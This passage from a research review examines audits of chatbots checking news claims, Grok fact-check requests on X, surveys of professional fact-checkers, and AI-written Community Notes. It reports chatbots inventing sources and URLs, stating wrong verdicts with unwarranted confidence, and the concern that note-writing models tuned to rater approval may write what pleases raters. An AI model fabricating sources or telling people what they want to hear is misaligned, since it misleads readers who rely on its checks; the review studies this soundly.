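| Hedged instead of neutral wording | Less over-reliance with first-person hedges in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues | Belief moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position, against 15.6, with opinions included (Wu and colleagues) |
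| Hedges matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | People recognised doubtful answers better but made no more correct decisions overall | No separate figure |
| Neutral instead of warm style (*The Decision to Verify*) | Odds of agreeing with the chatbot roughly halved | A similar fall, just short of significance |
| Confidence and source labels (Warren, Eser and colleagues) | Small effects on impressions, no measure of decisions | No measure of decisions |
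| Warnings that the AI may be wrong (Jain and colleagues) | Over-reliance continued, with no group that saw the AI's output without warnings | Unknown for the same reason |

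## Audits of current chatbots as checkers of claims

Audits put questions to products that people use and count the wrong answers. In most experiments so far, by contrast, researchers either set the AI's error rate themselves or used models that companies have since replaced. Error rates in audits published in 2026 range from under 10% to over 40%, depending on the product, the questions and what the auditors counted as an error. Audits don't measure how many readers would have believed the wrong answers.

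### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, picked 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also collected ordinary results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of the engines show above those results.

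In one story, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary pointed out that the premise was wrong.

An answer counted as a full debunk only if it opened by correcting the story, analysed the story or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. Each chatbot answered only 30 questions, so its score could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction by chance. The test is therefore better evidence about chatbots as a group than about which one is best.

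Some of the other answers were muddled. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it could find no official confirmation.

To compare AI tools with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The measure is lenient on search engines because a page with one good link among several false ones passes, even though the reader still has to pick out the good one.

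The average for AI summaries combines very different results from each search engine. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Bing no longer shows summaries for the questions it failed that the reporters sent to Microsoft, so repeating the test could overstate how much Bing has improved.

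NewsGuard's own regular audits have had similar results. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), companies had changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions and given them web access, which made them more useful for some questions and more likely to repeat falsehoods on others. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse at judging claims. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit tested 11 chatbots on only ten false claims, so the fall from 35% could be due to which claims NewsGuard chose.

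### Fake images and viral stories

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported less encouraging results than NPR. Over five months, it asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them, and recorded 39 major errors.

Many of the errors concerned images and videos. Grok said that an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism was real. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Other errors did not involve images or videos. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely claimed that the King had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about the mayor's policies.

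The table shows four cases in which at least one model was still wrong after Full Fact's article appeared.

| Item and mistake | Wrong before the article | Wrong after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, called real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, called real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
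| Video of a September 2025 march, said to show one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AI-generated video of a cost of living protest, called real | Grok | Grok |

In three of these cases, fewer models were wrong after the article. The article may have helped, but other outlets may also have covered the same fakes in the meantime. A published correction isn't always enough to fix the models' answers. Grok also made a new mistake after one article, denying that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

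The two audits are compatible. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers it collected, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. A chatbot that is usually right will still make many mistakes over five months of testing. The tasks also differed. NPR asked text questions about stories NewsGuard had fact-checked, so a chatbot with web access had a fair chance of finding a correction. Full Fact often asked about a picture or video, and the model had to work out when and where it was taken or whether it was fake. Full Fact also asked some questions before it had published anything on the subject. It did not test search engines, so people who looked up the same images might have done no better.

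### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, is the largest audit by journalists. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a sourcing problem in 31%.

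According to EBU (2025), 20% of the assistants' answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. For someone checking a claim, this figure is more relevant than the 45% of answers that had a significant problem of any kind, though a missing or misleading source also makes an answer harder to check. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. EBU and BBC also report that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

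*Introducing NewsBench*, published by Forum AI in May 2026, reports that the company put 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other topics to four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

These errors were often in details. A share price that was off by a few dollars counted as an error, even if the rest of the answer was right. Others were more serious. Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. AI judges marked the answers and agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time, so they may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

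Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In the same audit, 90% of election answers failed, but this figure also counts political slant and poor choice of sources as failures.

Another Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is closer to everyday use. Staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including simple factual questions and contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The common mistakes were presenting outdated information as current and giving one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ among its four nations. Such answers can mislead people about what they are entitled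 to, even without repeating a viral falsehood.

### Asking Grok on X

Users of X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact checks between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 17.8% of requests in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 asked Grok to verify something. Most users tagged Grok only once, and its replies typically reached few people besides the one who asked.

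Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers only a little more than half the time, but the professionals often disagree with each other too. Renault and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 posts in an earlier version of their study. Grok's public account agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% and Perplexity's on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%.

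Grok's 42% disagreement rate is therefore not its error rate, since professionals could not agree on a verdict for many of the posts. Similar rates of agreement also don't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional, because they count all disagreements equally. Two fact-checkers might differ over whether a post is false or only misleading, while Grok might call a false post true. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so at least one of them must have been wrong about each of those posts.

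Wack and Warren also studied what people ask about, collecting 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and using a Claude model to classify Grok's replies. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer in their final sample, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. As a check, they asked Perplexity about a sample of the posts. Excluding posts it could not resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

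If these verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people question on X are true. Audits that use only false claims don't test whether a chatbot recognizes true ones. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score in NewsGuard's audits but misjudge about half of those posts. The ChatGPT version that DeVerna and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem.

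For most of these posts, the only check available was Grok's reply, which typically arrived within a minute. Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts, and half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok. Indicator describes research in which participation in Community Notes fell after Grok's launch, so Grok may be replacing some human checks.

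### What the error rates can and can't be used for

| Audit | Products | Questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 30 about foreign falsehoods | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 chatbots | 3,136 about news and policy | Any factual error | About 30% |
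| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | 4 assistants | News questions in 14 languages | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok versions | Viral fakes and false claims | Major error | 39 errors, no rate |

Most of these rates fall between 20 and 30%, but this is partly a coincidence, because they measure different things. Forum AI and NPR would both fail an answer that repeated a Russian falsehood, but an answer with one wrong date would be an error for Forum AI and could still be a full debunk for NPR.

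None of these rates applies to ordinary use. NPR and NewsGuard chose stories spread to deceive people, and Full Fact chose fakes circulating widely enough to need an article. Someone who asks when a museum opens or whether a quotation is genuine will probably get fewer errors. The rates are therefore valid in the earlier formula for people's accuracy only if those people were checking the same kind of claim with the same product.

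Audits also go out of date quickly. Full Fact's tests included both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made some of the same mistakes, so not all of the errors came from outdated technology.

### Where the errors gather

Chatbots seem particularly weak at checking images and videos, though these may make up a small part of what people ask about. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "factcheck this" and would have missed people who asked "is this real?"

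Breaking news is harder to check than old news because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts while fake footage of strikes was spreading. During the 2026 war involving Iran, the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh published 92 fact checks and reports in less than six weeks. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that some of Grok's replies about the conflict were accurate and cited Factnameh or other professional fact-checkers. The quality of Grok's answers in a crisis may therefore depend partly on how fast people publish checks that it can find.

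Some topics never attract much reliable coverage. Lawfare gives the example of false corruption stories from a Russian influence operation called Storm-1516. These stories mention specific places, such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus, that other outlets may have written little about. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. People who searched for "engineered famine" met the same data void, but here the chatbot retrieves the bad results and repeats them as an answer. NPR noticed that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones.

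A chatbot may not use good sources even when they exist. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Web search improved the models' verdicts only moderately, although PolitiFact's fact checks were available online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries helped much more.

Chatbots' performance also varies by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese, and did worse in Spanish than in English. These rates include refusals to answer as well as false claims, so they overstate how often the chatbots would have misled people.

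### Whether wrong answers look doubtful

Wrong answers seldom come with a clear warning. DW describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which eight AI search tools failed to identify the source of news excerpts in 60% of cases. The researchers were particularly concerned by the "alarming confidence" of the wrong answers. Grok declines only about 2% of requests, yet at least some posts on X must be impossible to verify within a minute, which suggests that it also answers some requests without warning that it could not verify the claim.

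Credible-looking sources don't reliably indicate accuracy either. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. Differences between the chatbots support this. Claude had the best sources on average, but 41% of its answers contained an error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate, but it cited state-controlled media in 51% of its foreign policy answers, more than any other chatbot.

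Many answers give readers little to check. Of the Grok replies that Wack and Warren studied, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Google's AI summaries do show links, but the linked pages didn't support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims, according to research from Washington University in St. Louis cited by NPR. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up.

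Readers may misinterpret Grok's expressions of doubt. Of the posts Grok rated "mixed", Perplexity could resolve 167 and judged 100 of those accurate, so a reader who took "mixed" to mean "false" would have been wrong more often than right.

Asking a chatbot again may reveal some uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources a second time. This is one expert's experience, and the audit did not test it. But Full Fact's daily questioning found that some models answered the same question differently on different days.

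## What professional fact-checkers do and report

Most people in the experiments so far had no training and judged claims alone within a few minutes. Professional fact-checkers usually have more time, know more about sources, and have colleagues who review their work, which might protect them from a model's mistakes. But most of the evidence about professionals comes from surveys and interviews, which describe how they work and what they think of AI but don't measure how accurate they are with its help.

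### From a claim to a published verdict

The ten professional fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed in 2024 find claims on social media and through tips from the public, which can include rumours from private WhatsApp groups. At one Nigerian organisation, journalists propose claims, and staff decide at a weekly meeting which ones they can check and who will do it.

Six of the ten used AI to look for claims. A Full Fact tool picks out claims during live debates. The Nigerian journalist noticed that it flagged sentences with figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". Errors at this step do little harm, because a person still has to check whether the claim is true.

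Finding evidence is the core of the job, and professionals try to trace each fact to its original source. To check a migration figure, one Polish fact-checker looks for the migration authority's data or asks the authority for a statement, rather than citing a news article. When fact-checkers can't find the answer in documents, they call an expert. Automated systems mostly rely on Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact checks, so even an accurate chatbot answer may give a professional only a starting point.

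Six of the professionals described bad experiences with chatbots at this step. A Ukrainian journalist's team asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. Chatbots were more useful when people supplied the source, for example by uploading a long document and asking questions about it. Similarly, models in the tests made fewer mistakes when researchers gave them the right page.

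Fact-checkers usually decide on a verdict as a group. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published. An American journalist recalled redoing the checks on one story about seven times as the draft changed. The professionals doubted that AI could reach verdicts, partly because many claims are neither wholly true nor wholly false.

Fact-checkers then write an article that links to the data and tools they used, so readers can repeat the check. Some avoid paid AI tools because their readers couldn't use them. Several who aren't native English speakers use chatbots to improve their writing or summarise a finished fact check. This is less risky than asking a chatbot for a verdict, because the writer already knows what the text should say.

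### How many organisations use AI

The latest figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). In February 2026, the network surveyed its members, who commit to shared standards on sources and corrections, about the previous year. It received answers from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of its members. Of these, 53.3% had made AI tools part of their work, and another 27.7% had tested them without adopting them.

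| Share of organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI at all | 20% | 5.1% |
| Have formal guidelines on AI | 32% | 50.4% |
| Expect AI to support their work over the next three years | 66.9% | 73% |
| Expect AI to take the lead | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The most common use was research or information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), producing images, video or audio (37.2%), and writing or editing (30.7%). More organisations reported using AI for research than had made AI part of their regular work, so the 77.4% must include some that were only trying it out. "Research" could also mean anything from searching a document to asking a chatbot whether a claim is true. The survey therefore can't show how often a model's verdict influences the published verdict.

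Of the organisations that answered a question about disclosure, 40% said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact check, and 4.6% said they don't. Most of the rest said the question didn't apply to them.

For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations. Some only typed questions into a chatbot, while others worked for organisations that had built their own systems or offered a fact-checking chatbot to the public. They described AI as an assistant and kept people in charge of the work. Their complaints included invented information, sources that were hard to trace, and worse performance in some languages.

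Earlier interviews raised similar concerns. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), based on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations, lists lack of transparency among their worries. One professional quoted in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) said language models "make up arguments and non-existent URLs" to support a verdict. Some of these complaints are about models that companies have since replaced, and none of the interviews measured how often such errors reached a published article.

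### What professionals want from an explanation

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted an AI system to show its work as they do, including which sources it had checked, what it had searched for, and which part of the evidence supported the verdict. An American journalist said she would still click through to each source to check whether the AI had represented it accurately.

A model's written explanation may not be enough for fact-checkers who have to publish the steps of a check, since it doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its verdict. A log of the searches the model ran and the pages it opened would be more useful.

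Several professionals didn't know how to interpret confidence scores. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said that a score alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that a key report came from a scientist who had often had to retract papers.

Scores from detection tools influenced some fact-checkers when they checked images and videos. An Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated and becoming more confident when a detection tool gave the same answer. Such tools often give a percentage without showing what they found, so the fact-checker has little to verify. Several fact-checkers compared the results of different tools, which helps only if the tools don't make the same mistakes.

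### Journalists with and without an AI rating

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers judged eight news items, first without help and then again after seeing a truthfulness rating for each. The researchers prepared the ratings themselves but made them appear to come from an AI system, and they made two of the eight wrong.

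| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| The simulated AI | 75% | – |

The journalists gained almost nothing from the ratings, but they were more accurate than the system and so had little to gain. They also followed the two wrong ratings less than the crowdworkers did. Some participants saw a written explanation with each rating. The explanations helped the crowdworkers but made no clear difference to the journalists, only ten of whom saw them.

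This is encouraging but limited evidence that expertise reduces over-reliance. The researchers gave wrong ratings to one clearly true item and one clearly false one, to make the errors easier to spot. The result rests on only 54 judgements of wrong ratings, two from each of 27 journalists. People wrote the explanations, some of which came from fact-checking sites, so the experiment didn't test a language model's arguments. The journalists came from media outlets and may not have been full-time fact-checkers.

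*Beyond Transparency* also reports that explanations seemed useful to crowdworkers and journalists but did not consistently improve their performance. This finding may not be independent of the earlier experiment, because the paper's total of 406 participants matches the number of crowdworkers in that experiment.

These results do not show how professional fact-checkers would perform with a current chatbot that is right more often than they are. In that case, the scepticism that protected the journalists could make them less accurate.

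### Whether expertise and editing should help

Professional fact-checkers have habits that should expose many of a chatbot's wrong answers. Someone who traces every figure and quotation to its original source will notice when a chatbot has invented a quotation or relied on an outdated page. Fact-checkers also answer for their mistakes, and 20.4% of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed had faced lawsuits in 2025.

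Fact-checkers know how to check claims but may not know the subject, and they may move from migration statistics to vaccines within a week. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, also professionals, put in less effort when their AI system was better.

A second reader helps most when they check the evidence independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact-checker and an editor would each accept 40% of a model's wrong verdicts. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% of the wrong verdicts would get past both of them. But an editor who reads the finished article without opening the sources sees the same argument and the same misleading quotation that convinced the fact-checker. If they both miss the same errors, 40% still get through.

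Thorough review also takes staff. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff in 2025. Small teams have more reason to use AI to save time, but fewer people to check its output.

Accountability can also push people towards under-reliance. A fact-checker who publishes a chatbot's mistake may have to correct it in public, while one who ignores a correct answer loses only time. The doubts professionals express in interviews could therefore reflect sound judgement, excessive caution, or both. An experiment could distinguish these only by measuring fact-checkers' accuracy separately on right and wrong AI answers.

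### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes on X relies on volunteers instead of editors. They write short notes with sources under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving the ratings to people. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

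*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the team that runs Community Notes, describes how its AI writers work. They receive posts that users have questioned, including by asking Grok whether the posts are true. A new writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, such as whether at least 95% contain working links. X then limits how many notes it can write each day based on a score, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by its total number of notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

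By November 2025, the most prolific contributor to X's Community Notes was an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes since the start of September (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. The publication Indicator warns that this gives a few developers great influence over which topics and languages the notes cover.

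Evaluations of AI notes appear to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

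The choice of posts probably explains much of this difference. Human notes did about twice as well on the posts that Li and Bakker studied as they did overall, so notes seem to do better on posts that many users have questioned. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note and so had more time to collect ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore also compared ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post. AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), but the notes did not clearly differ in how many would have qualified for display. In the full set of ratings, politically neutral and left-leaning raters preferred the AI notes by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published estimates imply a gap of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which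 chatbots also handled badly in Full Fact's tests.

These studies measured whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true, though the two are probably related. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, but that study appeared before AI writers joined. X also trained one of its note-writing models on what people had previously found helpful. This could teach the model to be accurate and clear, but also to write in a way that raters like even when a note is wrong.

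A crowd offers protection that a person alone with a chatbot lacks. A note needs more than one persuaded reader to be displayed, and a partisan error will usually put off raters on one side. Requiring agreement across political lines helps less against a mistake that convinces everyone, such as a plausible date with a respectable-looking source. The process is also slow, typically taking about six hours for notes that reached a decision, far longer than Grok takes to reply.

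Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes with obvious errors that raters kept off the site, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. It also describes a false note that spread without raters' approval. In October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note saying that the video was from 2017. Only some X users could see the draft, and it never qualified for public display, but screenshots of it spread, and people who saw them could easily have taken the draft for a finished fact check. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was from the October protest, and the AI writer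 eventually published a correction.

The professionals interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that AI could help write community notes faster, but wanted people to supervise it. They thought the notes suited simple, low-stakes claims and wanted experts to handle the difficult ones. AI note writers already depend on such experts. The R Street Institute found that these AI writers often cited news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. If fact-checking organisations keep losing staff, AI writers may have fewer reliable fact-checks to cite.
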